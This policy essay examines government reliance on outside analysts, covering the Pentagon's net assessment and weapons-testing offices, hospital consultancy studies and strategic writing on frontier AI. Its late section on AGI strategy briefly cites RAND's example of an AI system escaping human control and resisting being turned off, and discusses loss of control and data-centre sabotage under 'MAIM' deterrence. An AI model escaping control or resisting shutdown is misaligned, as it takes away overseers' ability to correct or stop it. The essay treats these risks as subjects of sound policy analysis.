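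Net assessment means comparing a country's military position with its rivals', including how each side is likely to respond to the other. In the 1970s, for example, the Office of Net Assessment argued that new American bombers would lead the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defence, leaving less money for weapons that threatened the United States. Andrew Marshall directed the office from 1973 to 2015, and James Baker succeeded him.

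The office had about a dozen civilians and military officers and cost $10 million to $20 million a year (The New York Times, 2025). Much of the money paid for outside studies. The office often took on long-range research that others in the Pentagon avoided, so some of its work had no visible result. Many of its reports were secret, and the political scientist Eliot Cohen, quoted by The New York Times, wrote that some of the reports reached only one or two readers.

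Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had investigated the office's contracts for years, thought it was wasting money. In February 2025 he asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a list of the net assessments it had produced since 2007, and questioned whether the Pentagon still needed the office. Fox News (2025) reported some of the complaints behind his criticism. Adam Lovinger, an analyst in the office, had written to Baker in 2016 that he had heard colleagues call the contractors' studies "derivative" and "college-level". He said one contractor had copied material from a World Bank report.

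The Pentagon's inspector general also examined four studies, worth about $1 million in total, by the academic Stefan Halper. Officials in the office that commissioned them could not show that Halper had made the trips or met the people named in the statement of work, though the missing records do not prove that he did not. For one study, the contract paid a fixed price once the office accepted the finished work and did not require travel receipts. In Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model, this type of contract gives a supplier the strongest incentive to cut costs by lowering quality, and the buyer's main protection is staff who can recognise a poor study.

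A dozen people may have been too few for that. Halper's studies averaged about $250,000 each. If that price was typical, $15 million would have bought 60 studies a year, or five for each staff member, and the staff were also supposed to write their own assessments. Grassley's evidence therefore supports either closing the office or buying fewer studies and hiring more people to read them.

Andrew Krepinevich, a strategist who had worked in the office and later ran a think tank that did much paid work for it, defended it in *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025). His main example is China, which most people in Washington in the 1990s expected to join the American-led order as it grew richer. The office's analysts concluded that China's leaders wanted the means to overturn that order. Krepinevich also writes that the office had instructions to send its findings directly to the Pentagon's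 leaders so that other officials could not block or weaken them.

The China forecast was good, but one success does not show how often the office was right, and Krepinevich had an obvious reason to choose it. Outsiders cannot make a proper count because the reports are secret. The office's later work on AI also looks good in hindsight. In 2016 its researchers expected robotics and AI to make warfare cheaper and to reduce the value of very expensive weapons, and Ukraine has since used cheap drones to destroy costly Russian ships and air defences.

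### Is the office open or closed?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the closure of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment on 13 March 2025. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment* (2025) reports that his memo moved the civilians to other Pentagon jobs, sent the officers back to their services and ended all the office's contracts. The memo also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan a rebuilt office that would fit Hegseth's priorities. A Pentagon spokesman said the decision would focus resources on the most pressing national security problems.

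Politics probably played a part too. Halper had been an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The day after the order, a Pentagon social media account accused the office of involvement in the "Russian collusion hoax", according to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies. If the office was closed partly for political reasons, its closure is weaker evidence about the quality of its analysis.

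Two later accounts of the office's status seem to conflict. Washington Technology's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) calls the closure temporary and reports that the Pentagon reinstated a smaller version in October 2025. But the Department of Defense Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), which is current to July 2026, lists the director's post among former and disestablished positions. It gives 13 March 2025 as the end date for both the office and the post, and names no successor to Baker.

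Both accounts can be right, because the Pentagon's list covers senior positions and the relevant part also includes posts that still exist at a lower rank. Most likely, a smaller office has been working since October 2025 without a director who holds the old rank. Marshall and Baker were principal advisers to the Secretary of Defense. If their successor has to report through other officials, the office has lost the direct access to the Pentagon's leaders that Krepinevich described.

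The break lasted about seven months, and its effects are unknown. The office studied threats 20 or 30 years ahead, so a missed warning from 2025 might not matter until the 2040s. The order also removed the analysts and their contractors together, so the break did not test whether outside studies become less useful without expert readers.

### Cuts at the weapons-testing office

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the information it received about new weapons. Operational tests show how a weapon performs when ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. The armed services run the tests, and the office approves the plans, checks the results and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. A major weapon cannot go into full production until the office has reported on it. The office relied on the Systems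 and Analyses Center at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) for much of the technical work.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and to end all contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times (2026). IDA soon received notice that all its tasks for the office were over. Its president told employees that IDA could not maintain its staff numbers without the money, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* (2025). CBS News puts the office's civilian staff before the cut at 118, probably because it counts only the filled posts among the 126.

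Hegseth described much of the office's work as redundant or nonessential. He expected to save more than $300 million a year from a budget of about $377 million. Removing 96 civilian posts would save only $24 million, even at $250,000 a post. Most of the saving had to come from contracts and testing programmes, so in financial terms this was mainly a cut to outside support.

In November 2025 Hegseth gave a broader reason when he announced changes to how the Pentagon buys weapons: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Troops are in danger while they wait years for a better weapon, and the services have their own test organisations. The usual objection is that a service wants its weapons to pass, which is why Congress set up an independent office. Robert Behler, who ran the office in Trump's first term, said that about 30 people could not do everything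 the law required of the office.

Congress has since ordered a report on the effects of the cuts, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending act's passage, but the office had not delivered it by May 2026. Members of both armed services committees wrote in a letter released in August that the Pentagon had supplied no analysis to justify the reorganisation, and complained that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

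### What GAO found a year later

GAO examined the office between January and June 2026 and concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Staff responsible for individual programmes told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both, and named electronic warfare as one gap. The office had also lost the senior deputies whose rank put them roughly level with two-star generals when they argued with the services.

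The office's list of programmes fell from 265 in FY2024, before the cuts, to 173 in FY2025. In the four years before FY2025, it had stayed between 237 and 266. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, and others because the military had cancelled or merged them. The office also removed some that it decided it no longer needed to watch, and a shortage of staff could well have influenced those decisions.

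Dividing the number of programmes on the list by the number of civilian posts gives a rough idea of the workload. The post count includes administrative staff, so each specialist had more programmes than this.

| | Programmes | Civilian posts | Programmes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 265 | 126 | 2.1 |
| At the ordered level | 173 | 30 | 5.8 |
| At the September 2025 level | 173 | 45 | 3.8 |

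The last row reflects a partial recovery that Military Times reported. Even with that recovery and a much shorter list, the load per post was over 80% higher than before the cut.

Some of GAO's evidence comes from interviews with people who had watched most of their colleagues leave and who may have wanted the office to grow again. GAO found a greater risk of faulty weapons reaching troops, but no confirmed case. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because the testing office is the organisation most likely to discover and record such a fault, and a weaker office would probably find fewer faults even if there were more. As of June 2026 the office was analysing its own staffing and workload.

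### The test data that IDA held

IDA also managed the central collection of raw test data. When the Pentagon stopped IDA's contract, the office's remaining staff lost access to the collection for about two months. This happened just as they were taking over programmes from colleagues who had left, when they would have needed the old test results most.

The government had paid for these tests and the military had carried them out, but a right to the data did not guarantee that staff had a copy they could open. The Pentagon could have avoided this part of the disruption by keeping a second copy or ending the contract more slowly.

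GAO asked whether the Pentagon should develop its own repository, though it made no formal recommendation. A government-owned collection would protect the office from a dispute with one supplier and make IDA easier to replace. It would also cost money and need staff to maintain it, and it would not replace analysts who know, for example, that a sensor gave faulty readings in one year's trials. If only IDA's staff know such things, the office could own all the data and still depend on IDA to interpret them.

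### Staff and contractor lost together

The testing office may be the best documented of the three cases, with figures from before and after the cuts and an independent audit. But the same memo removed most of the staff and the contractor, so it is hard to separate what each contributed. When an analyst struggles with an unfamiliar radar programme, the reason may be the loss of a colleague who understood radar, or of the IDA specialist whom that colleague used to telephone.

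To separate the two effects, researchers would ideally observe the office with its full staff but no IDA, and with IDA but few staff. The first situation may have existed briefly in June 2025, since the contract ended within days and the office issued its layoff notices in stages until October. But employees who expected to lose their jobs were hardly working normally. The office came closer to the second situation once access to the data returned. If IDA's analysts had also all come back, the problems that staff still described in 2026 would be mostly due to the loss of colleagues; otherwise, IDA's absence remains part of the explanation.

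The two-month loss of data is the only effect with a clear cause, because it started when the contract stopped and ended when access resumed. The other changes overlapped. The office lost senior posts and secure workspace, closed two divisions and set up new units for cyber and space, while the Pentagon as a whole began to place more emphasis on speed.

There is a further problem if staff and contractors are complements, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies. If a cut removed both at once, how much each had contributed could not be determined even from perfect records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the office could properly review 100 programmes a year with both, 40 with its staff alone, 30 with IDA alone, and none with neither. Removing the staff first would reduce reviews by 70, and then removing IDA would reduce them by 30. Removing IDA first would reduce reviews by 60, and then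 removing the staff would reduce them by 40. The staff's share of the loss is therefore either 70% or 40%, depending on the order.

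## Statistics, surveys and audits on outside advice and internal capacity

Researchers with data on many organisations over several years can check whether those that bought more outside advice later employed fewer in-house staff. The case of an office that loses its staff and contractors in the same week can't show how the two normally affect each other. The most detailed studies of this kind of multi-year data are about management consultants in English hospitals, whose work is very different from nuclear strategy. For defence ministries, the evidence comes mainly from audits and a parliamentary inquiry.

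### Did consultants replace hospital managers?

*Beyond hollowing out* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2023) studied hospital trusts, the public bodies that run England's hospitals, using 641 yearly records from 2008/09 to 2013/14, with about 125 trusts covered each year. Trusts suit this kind of study because they do broadly similar work and report their spending on consultants in their accounts. The average trust spent £1.5 million a year on consultants, and the yearly figure almost trebled over the period.

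The researchers measured internal capacity by counting managers, who made up about 2.2% of staff, or roughly 90 people at an average trust. They separately counted the approximately 16% of managers who act as internal consultants, planning and designing changes to other people's work.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues doubted the hollowing-out claim because managers usually decide whether to hire consultants, and are unlikely to buy advice that would put them out of work. Hospital managers may welcome consultants as allies, because doctors have higher status than managers. Internal consultants have more reason than managers to keep outsiders away, because outsiders do the same work as they do.

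A simple comparison of trusts could mislead, because a hospital that is reorganising might hire both managers and consultants. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, which are factors that change the number of managers but can affect consulting only through them. Their three instruments were the previous year's consulting spending, competition between local hospitals, and the trust's total costs. A second model estimated the effects in both directions at once.

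| Effect | First model (standard error) | Second model (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' share of staff on consulting spending | 34.4 (19.9) | 170.0 (29.5) |
| Internal consultants' share of managers on consulting spending | −4.2 (1.6) | −18.5 (3.1) |
| Consulting spending on managers' share of staff | Not estimated | −0.009 (0.015) |

Trusts with more managers bought more consulting, the opposite of what would be expected if consultants were filling in for missing managers. The size of the effect is very uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level in the first model, and it is five times as large in the second. The researchers calculate that nine extra managers were associated with 3.4% more spending on consultants, but their coefficient implies nearly 8%.

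Trusts where internal consultants made up a larger share of managers spent less on outside consultants. In the first model, each extra percentage point, about one person at an average trust, was associated with roughly 4% less spending, or £65,000 a year.

The last row of the table shows the direct test of hollowing out. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of consulting on the number of managers, and concluded that consultants do not hollow out management. But the estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The point estimate implies that doubling a trust's consulting budget would cut managers from 2.2% of staff to about 1.6%, a severe loss. Allowing two standard errors either way, the true effect could be anything from the loss of every manager to an increase of more than half.

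### Hospitals that kept buying

In *The management consultancy effect* (2022), Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, largely the same team, used 495 yearly records from 2009/10 to 2012/13 to examine whether consulting creates demand for more consulting. They drew on a theory that managers hire consultants partly to feel in control of a confusing situation, and hire again when that feeling fades after the consultants leave and new questions come up. Consultants also have a commercial reason to look for further problems to solve. Earlier research had put repeat business at 50% to 70% of consulting firms' projects.

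After the researchers controlled for size, patient numbers and several other differences between hospitals, each extra £100,000 that a trust spent in one year was associated with about £59,000 more spending the next. They call this "demand inflation" and take it as support for the idea that clients can become addicted.

The figure of £59,000 is better evidence of habit than of growing dependence. If it holds from year to year, an extra £100,000 of spending leads to an extra £59,000 the next year, then £35,000, then £20,000. Trusts that spend more than others tend to keep doing so, but by a smaller margin each year. Such spending across the health service rose quickly, from £313 million in 2010 to £640 million in 2014, but the model cannot explain that rise because it removes changes common to all trusts in a given year.

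The pattern could also have causes other than habit. A trust with crumbling buildings and chronic debts may need help every year, and the controls would only partly account for that.

This result also undermines the earlier finding about managers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the previous year's consulting spending as one of their three instruments, which is valid only if past spending affects current spending solely through the number of managers. Sturdy and colleagues found that past spending strongly predicts current spending, which they explain by habit and repeat selling, neither of which involves the number of managers. Organisations with more managers may buy more consulting, but it is doubtful that the managers cause the buying.

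Sturdy and colleagues also found that trusts spending more on consultants were less efficient. Their main measure compares a trust's costs with the national average. Among trusts that relied heavily on outsourcing and on variable-cost private finance, every £550,000 spent on consulting was associated with costs about 1% higher. Based on figures in the 2023 study, an average trust spent roughly £280 million a year, so 1% is about £2.8 million, or five times the consultants' fee.

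Consultants could do that much damage by recommending a bad contract, but a crisis that raised costs and led the trust to call in consultants would look much the same in the data. The researchers tested whether inefficient trusts later spent more on consultants and found no significant evidence that they did, but this test would miss a crisis that raised costs and consultancy spending in the same year. They acknowledge that they have not proved causation, and they measured cost but not the quality of care.

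### From hospitals to defence ministries

Buyers of strategic analysis, like buyers of management consulting, often cannot judge the quality of the advice even after they have used it. Suppliers and clients in both fields also tend to know each other for years. An official unsure how China will respond to export controls may well feel better after commissioning a study, but be uncertain again six months later.

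Counting staff is a poor measure of analytic capacity, though. If a defence office kept all ten of its posts but its analysts gradually stopped doing analysis and managed contracts instead, the hospital researchers' method would record no change, yet this shift is one of the main things critics of outsourcing worry about. The hospital studies help test whether consultants replace staff, but they provide little evidence on whether the remaining staff lose their skills.

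The incentives also differ, because a consulting firm can grow by selling a hospital more work, while a defence FFRDC cannot compete for other federal contracts. Congress also limits how many staff years an FFRDC can sell to the Pentagon. Repeating Sturdy and colleagues' test on the Pentagon's study centres would therefore mostly measure how much work Congress allowed them to do.

That ceiling does not apply to the Department of Homeland Security's centres. GAO reports that in March 2023 the department raised the maximum value of its contract with MITRE, a non-profit that runs its systems engineering centre, from $862 million to $1.42 billion. The increase could reflect growing dependence or growing need, and one contract is not enough to tell which.

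The finding about internal consultants probably carries over best to government. An office whose own staff can model a missile exchange has less need to pay someone else to do it. This complicates the prediction that inside and outside expertise are complements, because the hospital data suggest that general managers and consultants may be used together, while specialists may replace consultants. The specialists may be doing the work themselves. They may also be keeping rivals out, which could save the office money but deprive it of outside criticism it needs.

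### Asking the consultants

Surveys can record beliefs and motives that accounts leave out. For *Management consultants and the United States' public sector*, Momani (2013) surveyed people at a professional conference in Florida in October 2012. Of 84 people at the session, 49 replied, and 37 of those had worked for public bodies in many fields, including defence, health and transport.

Most respondents thought governments hired consultants because civil servants lacked the knowledge, rather than the time, to do the work. The explanation they favoured most was that consultants bring new ideas. They did not generally think officials used consultants to approve decisions already made or to take the blame for unpopular ones.

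These answers are flattering, and Momani notes that consultants may describe their work in a way that makes them seem indispensable. Officials might answer the same questions very differently. Momani still calls the growing use of consultants further evidence of a hollowed-out state, but her survey cannot establish that because it did not measure what agencies' staff could do before or after the agencies hired consultants. One respondent mentioned governments hiring back their former support staff as consultants. If that is common, some of the expertise that leaves the payroll remains available to governments, though at a different price and with less control over it.

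Contract records avoid the problem of self-serving answers but have their own gaps. Howlett and Migone (2013), in *Policy Advice through the Market*, reviewed the evidence on policy consultants in Canada and noted the poor quality of the data. Government accounts often combine policy advice with other professional services, so a rise in total spending may have little to do with advice. Contracts also don't record whether the official who received the report understood it.

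Researchers can learn more by combining contracts with interviews. They can check an official's memory of a project against what the government bought, and ask why officials sought outside help. Work this detailed can probably cover only a few governments, too few to show how common any pattern is. People who left government in frustration may also be hard to find or unusually keen to talk.

### Australia brings work back inside

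Australia has been trying on a large scale to buy less outside advice and hire more staff, which should eventually strengthen a government if buying advice weakens it. The Labor government elected in 2022 ordered an audit of the federal workforce, which found that agencies had spent A$20.8 billion on external labour in 2021–22. This paid for the equivalent of nearly 54,000 full-time workers, including contractors and outsourced service staff as well as consultants.

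In October 2023 the Australian government adopted a rule that public servants should do agencies' core work and that agencies should use outside labour only in limited circumstances. It also created a small internal consulting unit, similar to the internal capacity associated with lower spending in English hospitals. Public anger at consultants contributed to the policy. Early in 2023 it had emerged that a partner at the accounting firm PwC had shared confidential government tax plans with colleagues, who used them to win clients.

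Agencies together aimed to cut outsourced core work by about A$527 million in 2024–25, equal to about 2.5% of total external spending in 2021–22. Much of the remaining spending pays for work such as computing and call centres, which has little to do with advice.

The targets are in dollars, so an agency can meet them without its staff getting better at analysis. For example, it might put a contractor on the payroll to do the same job. That could still help, because the agency is less likely to lose that person's knowledge of it when a contract ends. To find out whether skills have improved, the government would need a more direct measure, such as whether officials find more of the errors in the reports they receive.

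### The German defence ministry's consultants

Ursula von der Leyen, Germany's defence minister from 2013 to 2019, brought in outside consultants to help modernise the ministry's computing and weapons buying. She had also recruited Katrin Suder, a former McKinsey partner, as the senior official in charge of weapons procurement. In 2018 federal auditors criticised the ministry for awarding consulting contracts without proper competition and without showing that it needed the help.

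The parliament's defence committee turned itself into a committee of inquiry, took evidence from early 2019 and finished its report in June 2020. Members examined the contracts and the personal links between consultants and senior officials. Von der Leyen acknowledged that the ministry had broken procurement rules but defended the use of outside expertise. The governing parties did not hold her personally responsible, but opposition parties blamed her in a dissenting report.

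The affair is evidence that a defence ministry can lose control of how it hires advisers, but weaker evidence that the advisers made the ministry less capable. Von der Leyen argued that the ministry already lacked modern management and computing skills, much as the Pentagon's evaluation group had lacked scientists before it turned to IDA. The contracts also mainly covered administration and technology rather than strategy. Parliaments investigate ministries where something appears to have gone wrong, so such an inquiry cannot show how often consulting goes well.

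### How American agencies judge their research centres

A 2019 GAO audit of how the Pentagon oversees its five study and analysis centres found that all five had policies and practices against conflicts of interest. IDA, for example, uses an automated tool to check whether researchers or members of their households have ties to companies in the field they are about to study.

These rules cover shares, second jobs and family connections, but not the possibility that a centre will soften its findings to please its sponsor. Pentagon officials told GAO that the sponsor's control over a centre's business affairs helps to limit conflicts of interest. That may be true of conflicts with industry, but the Bureau of the Budget warned in 1962 that close control by one agency could make advisers less objective. GAO did not compare the centres' conclusions with their sponsors' preferences, so its audit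 cannot establish whether the findings favour the sponsors.

The Pentagon and the sponsors also did not track whether anyone carried out the centres' recommendations. Some officials objected that this would be a poor measure because a good study may contain no recommendations. RAND's Project Air Force had been tracking the implementation of its own recommendations since 2015, partly because this helped show its value to the Air Force.

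The sponsors' five-year reviews instead relied partly on success stories. The Air Force's 2015 review described 28 examples, chosen by RAND, from the 207 projects that Project Air Force had completed in five years. Some of the successes were large. According to the Air Force, one study of aircraft repair helped it save up to $300 million a year, several times the cost of the whole centre. A few results like that could justify the centre's funding even if most studies achieved little, but examples chosen by the supplier don't show what the other 179 projects achieved.

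In 2022 GAO examined all ten defence FFRDCs. Sponsors rated their centres every year, mostly by surveying the offices that had ordered the work. But the Pentagon office responsible for the whole programme was guaranteed access to these ratings only at the five-year reviews. GAO reports that the office collected technical results annually, but some sponsors resisted when it asked for more, such as spending on individual projects.

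Sponsors of six of the ten centres said that they struggled to measure effectiveness. A study's influence may take years to appear, and the benefit of avoiding a bad decision is hard to quantify. The Army was trying to develop a measure of return on investment for the Arroyo Center, based partly on whether findings had informed a decision by senior leaders. That would measure influence rather than accuracy, so a persuasive but mistaken study would score well.

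GAO recommended that sponsors report on performance every year, and the Pentagon agreed. Three years later, in June 2025, the Pentagon's policy change was still under review, according to GAO.

The Department of Homeland Security rates two centres, one run by RAND and the other by MITRE, by surveying the official in charge of each project. In FY2019 every official with a RAND project replied, but by FY2023 fewer than half replied for either centre. The office that oversees the centres based its annual assessments entirely on the survey, but had not checked whether the officials who did not reply would have answered differently.

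A low response rate can leave the true level of satisfaction very uncertain. Suppose that 46% of officials reply to a survey and 90% of those are satisfied (the 90% is invented for illustration). The satisfied respondents make up 41% of all the officials, so true satisfaction could be anywhere from 41%, if everyone who didn't reply was dissatisfied, to 95%, if they were all satisfied.

The office had also stopped analysing the written comments in depth in FY2022, when it replaced its long annual reports with slides, so it could see that a centre had scored badly but not why. GAO interviewed 17 officials who had managed projects, and only one said he had discussed with the office how his agency used the results. Most of what the office heard was about successes, which the centres supplied for their five-year reviews and the office sought out to promote the centres to the rest of the department.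 Homeland Security agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to examine a wider range of projects, some of them with disappointing results.

Even a survey that everyone answered would mainly measure satisfaction. GAO did not test whether the officials had the expertise to judge the analysis.

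## Who writes strategic theory about frontier AI, and who pays

Researchers at RAND and elsewhere began much of the best-known strategic writing on frontier AI on their own initiative, often with donors' money, though the State Department and the British Foreign Office have each commissioned a study. Most of this work concerns the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.

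### The action plan that the State Department bought

In November 2022 the State Department gave a $250,000 contract to Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed government employees on AI. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), took thirteen months and called for urgent government intervention. Harris, Harris and Beall consulted more than 200 people, some of them informally, in the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud computing companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI companies.

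They argued that competition leads AI companies to neglect safety and security. Someone could steal a powerful model and use it as a weapon, or a company could lose control of its own system. The plan starts with interim safeguards, including export controls. The government would use the time gained to train officials, prepare for emergencies and fund safety research. It would then create an agency to license AI development, and finally try to write the safeguards into international law.

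Harris and colleagues used the "breakout timeline" to measure how much protection their rules would give. The timeline is how long someone would need to train a model from scratch that matches the best current ones. They gave the example of rules under which training an equivalent of OpenAI's GPT-4 would take 18 months, even on worst-case assumptions.

Better training methods shorten this timeline even if nobody obtains more chips. If, hypothetically, they halved the necessary computing every year, training that took 18 months would take nine on the same hardware a year later. Harris and colleagues expected regulators to update their thresholds, but stricter limits on new chips do not take older chips out of use.

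The timeline also leaves out people who can download a model instead of training one. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, Wallsten (2026) points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the weights, the numbers that make it work. He expects that attempts to restrict access to AI will either fail from the start or weaken under constant pressure.

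The contract cost less than one staff year at the Pentagon's study centres, so the department could hardly expect the depth of RAND's bomber study. The plan also recommended more AI training for officials, and Gladstone already sold similar training. VentureBeat reported that Beall, one of the plan's three authors, left the company around the time of publication to start a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections. None of this makes the analysis wrong, but it means the department needed staff who could tell analysis from advocacy.

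Harris and colleagues warned that some of their recommendations might be flawed and said experts should vet them. The State Department attached a disclaimer that the report did not represent its views, and Congress has not created the licensing agency.

### Britain asks what happens when military AI fails

The British Foreign Office asked RAND Europe to study how attacks on AI systems used by armed forces or critical infrastructure might affect strategic stability. According to RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), earlier research had mostly considered what happens when military AI works well. The study looks at how attacks could affect credibility, escalation, trust and attribution, and recommends ways to make attacks rarer and less harmful.

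Suppose a country uses AI to sort radar signals, and the system suddenly stops reporting enemy aircraft. Its commanders may not know whether the sky is clear, the software has a fault or an enemy has fed it false data. If they suspect an enemy, they may fear that an attack is coming and they won't see it. That fear could push them to strike first, by Schelling's reasoning about surprise attack.

Secrecy is the main difficulty for a public study of this subject. Armed forces do not publish how their command systems use AI or how those systems fail under attack, so readers can follow the reasoning but cannot check it against real equipment. A government may also want other countries to stop attacking military AI while keeping the option to do so itself.

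### RAND's five problems and six strategies

RAND itself initiated its best-known work on AGI, a paper by Jim Mitre and the engineer Joel Predd. Mitre, a former Pentagon official who was then a RAND vice president, presented its argument to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones.

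Mitre later told RAND that people in the AI industry were "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many security experts did not know where the technology was heading. The paper was meant for both groups. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) then applied that paper's five problems to relations with China.

| Problem | Example | American and Chinese incentives, according to RAND |
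|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate in kind | Competition, conflict and cooperation |
| Systemic shifts in power | AI changes whether armed forces can hide from each other | Competition and cooperation |
| Empowered non-experts | A model coaches an amateur in making a dangerous weapon | Cooperation |
| Artificial entities | An AI system escapes human control and resists being turned off | Cooperation |
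| Instability | Fear of a rival's progress leads to a pre-emptive attack | Cooperation and competition |

The list is most useful for showing that a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Mitre's example was a government crash programme to build AGI, like the Manhattan Project. Such a programme might keep the United States ahead of China, but it might also provoke China into racing. A moratorium would reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system, but a country that ignored it could take the lead.

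However, a list of problems is not yet a theory without an account of which matters most and how rivals will behave. If, as in RAND's application to China, the prospect of a wonder weapon gives both countries reasons to compete, fight and cooperate, almost any behaviour would fit the prediction.

The first two problems also point towards different policies. If AGI suddenly produces a decisive weapon, being first is worth a great deal. But Mitre cites the history of military innovation as evidence that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it, in which case a few months' lead might be worth little. An official choosing between speeding up research and training the armed forces to use existing models needs some idea of which problem is more likely.

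In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) tried to get closer to choosing a strategy. They thought government plans, including the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, concentrated on keeping a technological lead and paid too little attention to how AI would change the economy, education and the armed forces. After surveying existing strategy documents, they described six archetypal strategies and some "no-regret" steps that any comprehensive strategy could build on.

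The bomber study also favoured an option that did well under many assumptions, but it compared complete alternatives and chose one. A step that suits every strategy does not help officials choose between strategies, and they may still regret taking it if it uses money that another measure needed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The most ambitious attempt at a theory is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. No government commissioned it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Wang was running Scale AI at the time, a company that sold services to AI developers and the Pentagon.

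Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from the idea that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would threaten every other country, because the state that built it could dominate its rivals or lose control of it and cause a disaster for everyone. Rivals would therefore try to stop that state. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the expected response as cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. If every government knows this, none should rush to build superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

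Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack before its rival has finished building anything, whereas a nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack. MAIM also depends on AI projects remaining easy to damage, although nuclear theorists wanted weapons to be hard to destroy. Data centres play roughly the part that cities played in the Cold War, as valuable targets that each side leaves exposed. But if the same data centres also run military systems, they are weapons as well, and attacking them could start the kind of crisis that the British study examined.

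A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a rival's project has probability *p* of producing superintelligence, which would cost a state *S*. Sabotage would stop the project with probability *q* and would cost the saboteur *K*, including any retaliation. Sabotage is worth it if

*p > K ÷ (q × S)*.

Let *S* be 100. A covert cyberattack that costs 5 and works half the time makes sense once the state thinks the project has more than a 10% chance of success. If better security cuts the attack's chance of working to one in ten, the threshold rises to 50%. For a missile strike that costs 60 and works nine times in ten, the threshold is about 67%.

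The figures are invented, but they illustrate an objection in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper that also opposes the race MAIM would prevent. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic missiles alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable. Companies have good reasons to improve their security anyway, to keep thieves out.

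Another objection is that governments cannot directly observe *p*, the probability that a project will produce superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the theory's originators admit. For example, an ordinary project might have a 2% chance of producing superintelligence and a dangerous one 60%, but a state might be unable to tell them apart. If it thinks half of all projects are dangerous, it will give each a 31% chance and sabotage them all, including the ordinary ones. If it thinks only one in ten is dangerous, the average is about 8%, below the 10% threshold, and it will leave even the dangerous ones alone.

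Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the theory in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They believe capable states would have the impulse to sabotage with or without MAIM, and argue that the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into a workable system of deterrence. This is a reasonable answer to critics who think MAIM would create the danger. It is a weaker answer to the problem of observation, because measures such as agreed limits on AI projects also require each side to know what the other is doing.

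The theory has at least given analysts something definite to dispute. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* describes it as probably the most widely discussed treatment of the risk that a race to superintelligence will lead to war. RAND has also begun to commission strategic theory from others. Its researchers and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs centre, commissioned papers from experts in AI, international relations and national security for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

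### What RAND learned from its crisis games

RAND also studies AGI through games in which people play senior officials in an imaginary crisis. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of sessions for policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners. In the format it describes, a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the other participants play members of the cabinet-level committee that advises the president on security. They discuss what the crisis means, consider options from their imaginary staffs and agree on a recommendation.

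In one scenario about domestic unrest, China runs an online campaign that exploits Americans' anger about jobs lost to AI and fears about its safety, and the crisis escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND ran this game in seven two-hour sessions between June 2025 and April 2026. The players included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND's own researchers. Note-takers recorded the discussions on a standard form, and the research team looked for themes that recurred across sessions.

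RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) reports that players struggled to determine who was responsible in time to respond, because protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. They thought ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be too weak or too slow. State and local officials might face the attacks first, without good communication with federal agencies. The research team's recommendations included faster information sharing, clearer legal authority and prepared plans for working with AI companies and allies.

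The finding about state and local officials is the kind a game can produce. Players who have to decide who will telephone a governor may discover that nobody knows, and the government can then check whether the same gap exists in reality. Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials, valued them because no analyst can list the things that would never occur to him. Girven, one of the researchers behind the RAND games, likewise says they are meant to help people prepare rather than to predict events.

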